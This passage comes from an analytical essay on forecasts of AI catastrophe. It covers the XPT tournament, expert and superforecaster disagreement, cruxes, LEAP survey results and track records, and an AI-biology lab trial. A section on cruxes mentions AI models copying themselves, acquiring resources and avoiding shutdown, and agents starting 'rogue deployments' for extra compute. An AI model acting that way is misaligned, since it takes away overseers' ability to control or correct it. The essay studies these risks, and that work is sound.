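Forecasts of extinction by 2100 also cannot be scored in time to reward accuracy. The institute therefore asked participants for their own probability, with no reward attached, and rewarded them for accurately predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, which it would soon know. This method is called reciprocal scoring. If two panels cannot communicate, and each earns money by matching the other, their best way to reach the same number may be to work out the truth. Karger warned that this depends on whom people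 have to predict. Someone paid to guess a random New Yorker's answer to a hard question might just say 50 per cent.

The institute tested the idea on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third earned money for being right, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unrewarded group. This is encouraging, but on extinction, two panels' forecasts could also match because both chose the same figure from a well-known book. In any case, the medians people usually quote from the XPT are the participants' own probabilities, which earned them no reward.

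### What the two groups predicted

The table shows median forecasts for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are those who work on that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Something outside human control, such as an asteroid, causes extinction | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
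| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| A catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The groups agreed about asteroids and other natural dangers, where they had millions of years of records, but disagreed where they had to rely on judgement. So the experts do not give higher probabilities than the superforecasters to every unlikely disaster, and both groups can assign very small probabilities when they have data.

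Most of the disagreement about AI extinction is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. The experts' median probability of catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe suggests that the experts expected about one AI catastrophe in four to kill everyone, and the superforecasters about one in six. These figures are rough because medians don't strictly divide like this. Those who thought extinction unlikely pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt them down.

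The groups were much closer on what AI would be able to do. The median expert expected advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050 respectively. But the experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters 2 or 3 per cent. The superforecasters seem to have expected capable systems to change the world much more slowly than the experts did.

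In a closing survey, the superforecasters estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 if AI that could replace human labour, or transform the economy as deeply, arrived by 2070. Their median was 1 per cent, compared with 0.225 per cent in the same survey without that assumption. The assumption raised their median more than fourfold, which gives a rough idea of how much timing matters, but still left it at a third of the AI experts' figure. A developer with private evidence of fast progress could use this kind of conditional forecast.

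### Four months of argument

The participants wrote more than five million words of explanation but changed their forecasts little. In their first, private forecasts, the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5 per cent. By the end, the medians were 3 and 0.38 per cent. The gap in percentage points fell by about half, but the experts' figure was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

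If the groups had treated each other as peers and averaged their first forecasts in log odds, both would have ended at about 1.8 per cent. The experts moved toward that figure, while the superforecasters moved slightly away from it.

Even the fall in the experts' median may not have come from persuasion. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that news about AI safety at the time could have reassured the experts. Experts also dropped out more often, at 51 per cent compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. If the most worried experts left first, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks the people who left mostly would not have changed their forecasts.

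He read many of the exchanges as they happened. In one, an expert said he had based his forecasts on Ord's book, a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion got no further. In other exchanges, participants revised their forecasts after someone reminded them of a fact they had forgotten.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement in participants' forecasts hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence about the future as ideal reasoners would. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where they would never be proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants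 also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because someone could reasonably expect ordinary progress for a few years and disaster later, and would then produce the same pattern of forecasts. The institute also found that the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This second finding is less damaging than it looks, because predicting other people's opinions well is weak evidence of good judgement about AI. People often assume that others think as they do. A participant who did so could predict both medians fairly well if their own estimate was 1 per cent, but would be far off if it was 25 per cent.

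### The 2023 follow-up

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed even more, an exercise it describes in a summary of its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. One group had 11 AI sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The other had 11 domain experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts.

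In April and May 2023, the participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, debating online and talking on video calls, some of them with invited experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

At the start of the debate, the median sceptic saw a 0.10 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned expert saw a 25 per cent chance. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Several participants attributed their changes to wider events in AI rather than the debate. Each group had only 11 people, so one or two of them could have moved its median.

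### Questions that might change their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They considered about 40. For each, they estimated the chance of a yes and how likely catastrophe would be after a yes and after a no.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar independent body, would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, all without human help. The sceptics gave this about a 1 per cent chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. To be consistent, they should then lower it slightly if the answer turned out to be no. Calling that lower estimate *x*,

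0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x*

so *x* is about 0.09 per cent. A yes would make them ten times as worried, but because they hardly expect one, they expect to move by less than 0.02 percentage points on average. The concerned group would also learn something from a no, because it would mean that years of progress had not produced these dangerous abilities.

The institute calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned expert, one of the best cruxes should close 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5 per cent of it. Several answers together might do more, but the study did not test this. People may also be poor at predicting how they would react. Still, a developer can't expect one test result to make these outsiders agree, and even a finding both groups would find alarming would leave the sceptics' estimate of the risk at about 1 per cent.

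The METR question can stay open until 2030. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, discussing METR's work on "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without permission, argued that models in mid-2026 would have a motive to start one mainly because the extra computing power would help them finish their tasks. Such behaviour would be relevant to only part of the question, because a yes also requires models that can keep running when people try to shut them down. Readers of the institute's report on the follow-up noticed that this condition is vague. It might be enough for a model to rent servers from several companies and restart any copy that went down, or the model might have to break into secure computing centres. The first is much easier, so the sceptics may have had the harder version in mind when they answered 1 per cent.

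The two groups differed on the other leading questions. The concerned experts would learn most from whether AI alignment researchers changed their minds by 2030, and they also cared about whether great powers went to war. The sceptics would learn most from whether XPT superforecasters came to see at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction from AI. They also wanted to know whether technology that could kill everyone was on its way, and whether an AI system had deliberately swung an election. Each group cared much less about whether the other group's peers changed their minds. To persuade both groups, a developer would need to publish different evidence for each.

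In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) continued the search for informative questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 more questions.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups nearly agreed about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a very large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned expert gave a 40 per cent chance. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90 per cent among sceptics and 88 per cent among concerned experts.

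The two groups disagreed about what happens after that. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many odd jobs would still need people long after AI could do most mental work.

If the sceptics had spread their 30 per cent evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 per cent would fall before 2100. That figure can be consistent with the 0.12 per cent they gave to existential catastrophe, because it covers a much wider range of harms. The wide range also makes the agreement less impressive, because one person may have been thinking of extinction and another of a miserable but populated world. Even so, many sceptics called their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. They differed from the concerned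 group mainly in thinking there was more time to prepare.

### Why the groups disagree

The institute first suggests that the two groups may disagree about how quickly the world changes. The sceptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to end suddenly. The concerned experts started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. In their view, people will be in danger as soon as AI becomes much more capable than humans.

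A second explanation is that the concerned group trusted arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did. The sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much with forecasting and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Each added step does make a catastrophe scenario less likely. A scenario that requires five independent events, each with an 80 per cent chance, has about a 33 per cent chance of happening.

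But the same arithmetic can support the concerned group. A reader of the summary pointed out that when this group described its own position, its first point was that survival requires many things to go right. If avoiding catastrophe takes five independent successes with an 80 per cent chance each, humanity has only a 33 per cent chance of avoiding it. The sceptics left this point out when they described the concerned group's position, so they may have understood their opponents less well than the institute believed. The calculation can't settle whether safety or disaster is the normal outcome, because each side has to assume one or the other before multiplying.

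The third explanation is a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They may see the world as fragile. They may also think, reasonably, that the risks are connected, for example because AI could help people make biological weapons. In 2023, the sceptics saw a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of coordinated decisions or high costs. The concerned group put this at 4 per cent.

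Yet the sceptics expected lower human well-being than the concerned group did in a future where people used powerful AI and survived.

These explanations have different consequences for a developer. If the groups differ mainly on timing, the developer can share its measurements with both and ask them to forecast again. If they differ in worldview, the members of each group probably share many of their errors, so adding a hundred people to either group would provide little new information.

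### Who took part, and how seriously

The tournament's experts were not a random sample of their fields. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, an open call from 2022, invited people to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. The organisers also approached universities, companies and research groups, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and analysts chose the experts based on their publications and work histories. Of the experts, 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Since that movement has long worried about AI, this may have raised the experts' estimates.

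Karger accepts the criticism and says he would recruit from a clearly defined population next time. But selection could also have worked the other way, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned Karger down because they thought the risks were too small to be worth their time, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also notes that the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier surveys.

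Some participants complained about the quality of the others. One said the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he was not one. One of his teammates thought humanity could end only if God decided to end it. Another participant saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. Medians limit the effect of a few absurd answers, but they are not very informative if many people answered carelessly.

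Others blamed the format. The organisers encouraged people to spread their effort over dozens of questions, and written comments from mostly anonymous teammates could take more than a week to arrive. Karger agreed that there were too many questions and that the debates needed more structure, but replied that critics can always ask for more hours of discussion. He said he had seen excellent conversations as well as some that resembled two ten-year-olds arguing. The 2023 exercise weakens much of this complaint, because the groups' views still hardly changed with a single subject, video calls and a median of 80 hours' work from the sceptics.

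The background notes on AI may also have influenced the answers. They listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5 per cent, and the AI experts' first median was close to that, at 6 per cent. However, the superforecasters had the same notes and answered 0.5 per cent, so the notes alone can't explain the gap.

The form of the question could matter more. In the institute's survey of the public, estimates of the risk of AI extinction fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million once people saw examples of rare events. When the institute later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained, so they may have meant only that the risk was very low. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, nobody had tried this on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to probabilities, but until someone runs the test, nobody knows whether 0.38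 per cent is a considered figure or a way of saying "very unlikely".

### More recent estimates

Participants in the XPT last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A developer that quotes their 0.38 per cent forecast of extinction by 2100 in December 2026 is therefore using an opinion formed before they had seen any of the systems now in use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the tournament's short-term forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by then, but the extinction forecast has had no such test.

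Newer surveys of researchers give higher figures. In the survey of 1,580 AI researchers that Alexander cited in 2026, more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. This outcome is broader than extinction, which explains some of the difference from the XPT experts' 3 per cent. The researchers also didn't debate their estimates for months, as the XPT experts did. The 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that familiarity with AI safety matters too, so an "expert" median depends on which experts answer.

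Some of the highest recent estimates, such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent and Christiano's 50 per cent, come from people with ties to AI companies. These are individual opinions about different outcomes and can't replace a new round of the tournament.

Not all accurate forecasters give low estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a small group with an excellent record in forecasting contests, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not kill everyone, but the gap between this estimate and that of the XPT superforecasters is far too large for the difference in wording to explain easily. Forecasters with good records on short-term questions evidently can still disagree about AI.

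### What half weight does to a developer's estimate

Suppose a developer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, outsiders put it at 0.38 per cent, and the developer weights the two estimates equally in log odds. The combined odds are the square root of the product of the two odds. The developer's odds are about 0.053 and the outsiders' are about 0.0038, so the combined odds are about 0.014, or a chance of 1.4 per cent. If the developer instead gives the same weight to the concerned experts, who put the chance at 20 per cent, it ends up at about 10 per cent.

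| Outsiders the developer listens to | Their median | The developer moves from 5% to |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in 2023 | 0.12% | 0.8% |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | 1.4% |
| XPT AI experts | 3% | 3.9% |
| The 1,580 AI researchers | at least 10% | at least 7.1% |
| Concerned experts in 2023 | 20% | 10.3% |

The outcomes in the table range from extinction to a severe loss of human power, so a real developer would have to ask every group about the same outcome. Whether its estimate rises or falls would still depend on which group it asks. People who favour giving outsiders heavy weight usually expect them to restrain a developer. But if a developer starts at 5 per cent, both groups of XPT forecasters would lower its estimate, which would weaken the case for restraint.

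The developer could also get almost any estimate between 1.4 and 10.3 per cent by mixing superforecasters with concerned experts. If concerned experts made up about 63 per cent of the outside opinion, the developer's estimate would stay at 5 per cent. A developer that wants to be honest with itself should therefore choose its outsiders, and decide how to combine their forecasts, before it sees them.

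A developer should also ask how each group was chosen. The institute chose the concerned experts and the sceptics for their views on AI risk, so neither group's median measures what experts or forecasters generally think. The selection argument gives a developer some reason to consult worried people who stayed out of the industry, but not to treat a group chosen for its worry as neutral. The XPT superforecasters were closer to a group chosen without regard to its views on AI, though they knew less about the subject and their forecasts are four years old.

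Karger advises trying both groups' figures to see whether the decision changes. If a developer would continue its programme at 1.4 per cent but stop at 10.3 per cent, its policy depends on which group it trusts. The evidence does not support choosing one group over the other, so the developer should be unsure of its policy.

The XPT participants agreed more about which risks should get resources than about how likely those risks were. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major risks to humanity, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. They apparently thought AI was less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but that too few people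 were working on AI risk.

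## Whose forecasts about AI have come true

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100, but the same people have made many predictions about AI that came due between 2024 and 2026. If one group had been consistently right about these, a developer would have some reason to trust it on the open questions. The results also give a rough idea of whether people inside AI companies predict AI progress better than outsiders do.

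### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's shorter-term questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI's performance on well-known tests. The table shows the probability that each group had given in 2022 to the result that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

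| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts' average probability for the four results was about 2.5 times the superforecasters', and this ratio is a safer guide to how much the results favour the experts than multiplying the probabilities. Multiplying them gives about 65 to 1, but it assumes that the results were independent. The rapid improvement of language models explains all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

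The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters. The experts may have done better on AI partly because people who work on a technology expect a lot from it, and AI happened to advance quickly.

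Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change, and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

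The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant's forecast by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, and none that they beat extrapolating the trend. A developer should therefore prefer a group's median to any one forecaster's number, and ask for good reasons before accepting either over a simple extrapolation.

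The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk were all close to zero. The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term risk to trust. Thirty-eight questions measure accuracy only roughly, so the tournament could have missed a modest relationship.

Even a real relationship might not have changed a developer's estimate much. Suppose a developer thinks the superforecasters (0.38 per cent) and the AI experts (3 per cent) are equally likely to be right about the risk of extinction. Its estimate would be 1.7 per cent. If the AI results counted as 2.5-to-1 evidence for the experts on this question too, the estimate would rise to 2.3 per cent.

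### The LEAP panel

The XPT participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, which may explain why they missed what followed. LEAP's panellists had watched AI improve for three years, but early results suggest that they still expected it to slow down.

In late 2025, experts surveyed by LEAP forecast the best score on the hard questions in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems. The experts had in effect predicted two correct answers and GPT-5.2 gave five, so the percentages make the error look larger than it was.

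Other forecasts missed by more. Todd (2026) reviewed his own answers as a LEAP panellist and those of other groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. He was more bullish than most of the panel, yet AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

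The panel also forecast time horizons. METR publishes two figures that are easily confused, one for 50 per cent success and a shorter one for 80 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and used the 80 per cent measure. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the experts' forecast could be right only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year.

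METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that 50 per cent time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models had since reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. If the 80 per cent time horizon has grown at the same pace since May, it will be about 14 hours by the end of the year, four times what the experts predicted.

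These tasks are tidier than most real work, though. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their models perform in the companies' own research. At 80 per cent success, the models' public test scores implied time horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI had measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecasters who underestimated test scores may therefore have been less wrong, or not wrong at all, about how much useful work AI would do.

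### What LEAP's panel expects next

The same spring survey included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of skill in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system has to do this on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

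The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median date for agreement was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. People often quote the 2050 date without this condition. Including the 20 per cent chance that the panel doesn't agree this century, the date by which agreement has even odds is closer to 2057. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is a narrower system than AGI, but the two groups can hardly both be right about the general pace of progress.

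Asking people to predict what a panel will say can also confuse them. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* because of an error involving a question framed this way.

Superforecasters used to expect slower AI progress than experts did, but they now expect faster progress on some questions. In 2022, they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. In the 2026 survey, their median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

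In the summer of 2025, the institute asked both groups how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered again nine months later, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.5 to 7.9 and the experts' from 7.9 to 8.1. A developer that still uses the superforecasters' 2022 figures as a reason for calm is quoting people who now expect AI to have a larger impact than they did before. These answers don't show whether they also changed their minds about extinction, since a technology can transform the economy without causing extinction.

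### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

The forecasters in Epoch AI's review of predictions for 2025 were nearly the opposite of the XPT's sceptics. The AI Digest website had recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

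| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is an expert human's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
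| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents did well on most of the tests, but they overestimated public concern and badly underestimated revenue. They underestimated revenue mainly because it grew almost fivefold in a year, when many of them had expected it to double or triple. The survey had also given them an out-of-date starting figure.

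Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for cyberattacks, 65 per cent for acting autonomously and 30 per cent for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by, and the outcome depended on OpenAI's decisions about its own models. Still, the group did much worse on these questions, which were the closest in the survey to catastrophic risk, than on those about test scores.

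Within the group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. These results show that the people most worried about AI still made sensible forecasts for the next year, but not that they predict its future best.

Even Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, soon decided that her forecast for 2026 was much too low. She had predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, on the 50 per cent measure, with a 60 per cent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she explained that Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 METR tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. She now guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

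METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her original forecast than to the correction. But METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the figure doesn't show which was right. This is a growing problem. When models solve nearly everything in a test, evaluators have to replace it, and no one can then check forecasts about the old test.

Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 held up better. She gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance for each of five harder ones, which implies about five successes in total. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by mid-August AI had clearly managed two: playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple story game. A fourth,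 writing a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal, was debatable, because AI had proved good enough results but perhaps could not explain them well enough. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted, but warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which are also easier for AI.

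Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred, including those for 2025 in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace when they averaged by category, but at a median of 84 per cent when they treated every prediction equally. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd points out that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that time.

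Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. Open Philanthropy examined an earlier Metaculus tournament about AI and found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress. A developer that shifted every outside forecast a year or two earlier would have done well recently, but this approach assumes that the recent pattern will last.

### Biology: better on paper than in the laboratory

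Forecasters have made errors in both directions about AI and biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

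Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute and the non-profit SecureBio then tested virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. The paper on the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, also reports that the experts expected the risk to fall back to about 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

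Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had already risen fivefold without their knowing it. But a model that can answer virologists' questions may not be able to help a beginner do a virologist's work. A laboratory trial by Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology, tested this more directly.

The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks, the necessary materials and very few instructions. They had to complete three tasks involved in building a virus: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet with several AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biology safeguards removed. Of those with only the internet, 6.6 per cent completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of those who also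 had AI.

Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict these results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least, even though the virologists knew the laboratory work best. But the virologists mainly misjudged what beginners could do without AI, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work once was. They expected AI to add 10 percentage points and the superforecasters expected it to add 8, so the two groups were about equally wrong about the effect of AI itself. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically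 significant.

The trial was also small. Its percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it. If AI had raised the success rate to 16 per cent, as the superforecasters predicted, a group of that size would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of four or fewer successes. If AI had raised it to 10 per cent, the chance would have been about 1 in 10. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large effect most people expected, but it cannot rule out a modest one, and it does not cover any model released since.

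Developers can learn more from how the forecasters responded to the results than from who won. When 65 of them answered a second survey three months later, 26 had lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 had not changed it and 9 had raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the estimates moved much closer together. The trial measured something directly relevant to the question, and its results seem to have helped bring the estimates together, though seeing each other's forecasts may also have contributed. Months of argument in the XPT had not produced similar convergence on the risk of extinction from AI.

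Before seeing the results, the forecasters who best predicted how novices would perform in the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 per cent, not very different from everyone else's 0.3 per cent. A forecaster's accuracy about the trial was therefore little guide to their view of the larger danger. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7 per cent. A developer could use such answers to decide in advance what it would do if a new trial went badly.

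### Predictions from inside the companies

Company leaders seldom attach probabilities to their predictions or define their terms, which makes the predictions hard to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as wrong. Three of the four came from heads of AI companies. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only correct prediction was that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than what the companies believe privately.

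Some of the leaders' less famous predictions did better. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes Amodei as saying in 2023 that within two or three years, talking to a model for an hour could be like talking to "a generally well educated human". That is a fair description of the models of 2025 and 2026, though it is too vague to grade strictly. His best-known forecast is still open. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying at Davos in 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

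Todd concludes that company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only by a little. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. By comparison, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such fast progress in mathematics. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

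Being a year too early is a much smaller error than being 28 years too late, which supports the argument that insiders see things outsiders do not. But Todd chose from public remarks, and a window of six to 18 months is generous. The fairest test would be to give insiders and outsiders the same questions and score them separately. LEAP could do this, since some of its panellists work for leading AI companies, but the institute counts them among the experts in its summaries.

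If leaders tend to predict advances too early and outsiders too late, a developer can get a more accurate forecast by combining their predictions, because the errors partly cancel. However, the leaders' record doesn't help a developer judge their views on safety, because someone can correctly predict that AI will soon do a researcher's job and still be wrong that it will follow instructions.

### AI forecasters

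Developers can now ask AI itself for forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, run by a program that guides it through a long research process. The program may have the model search for news, divide the question into parts and combine several estimates.

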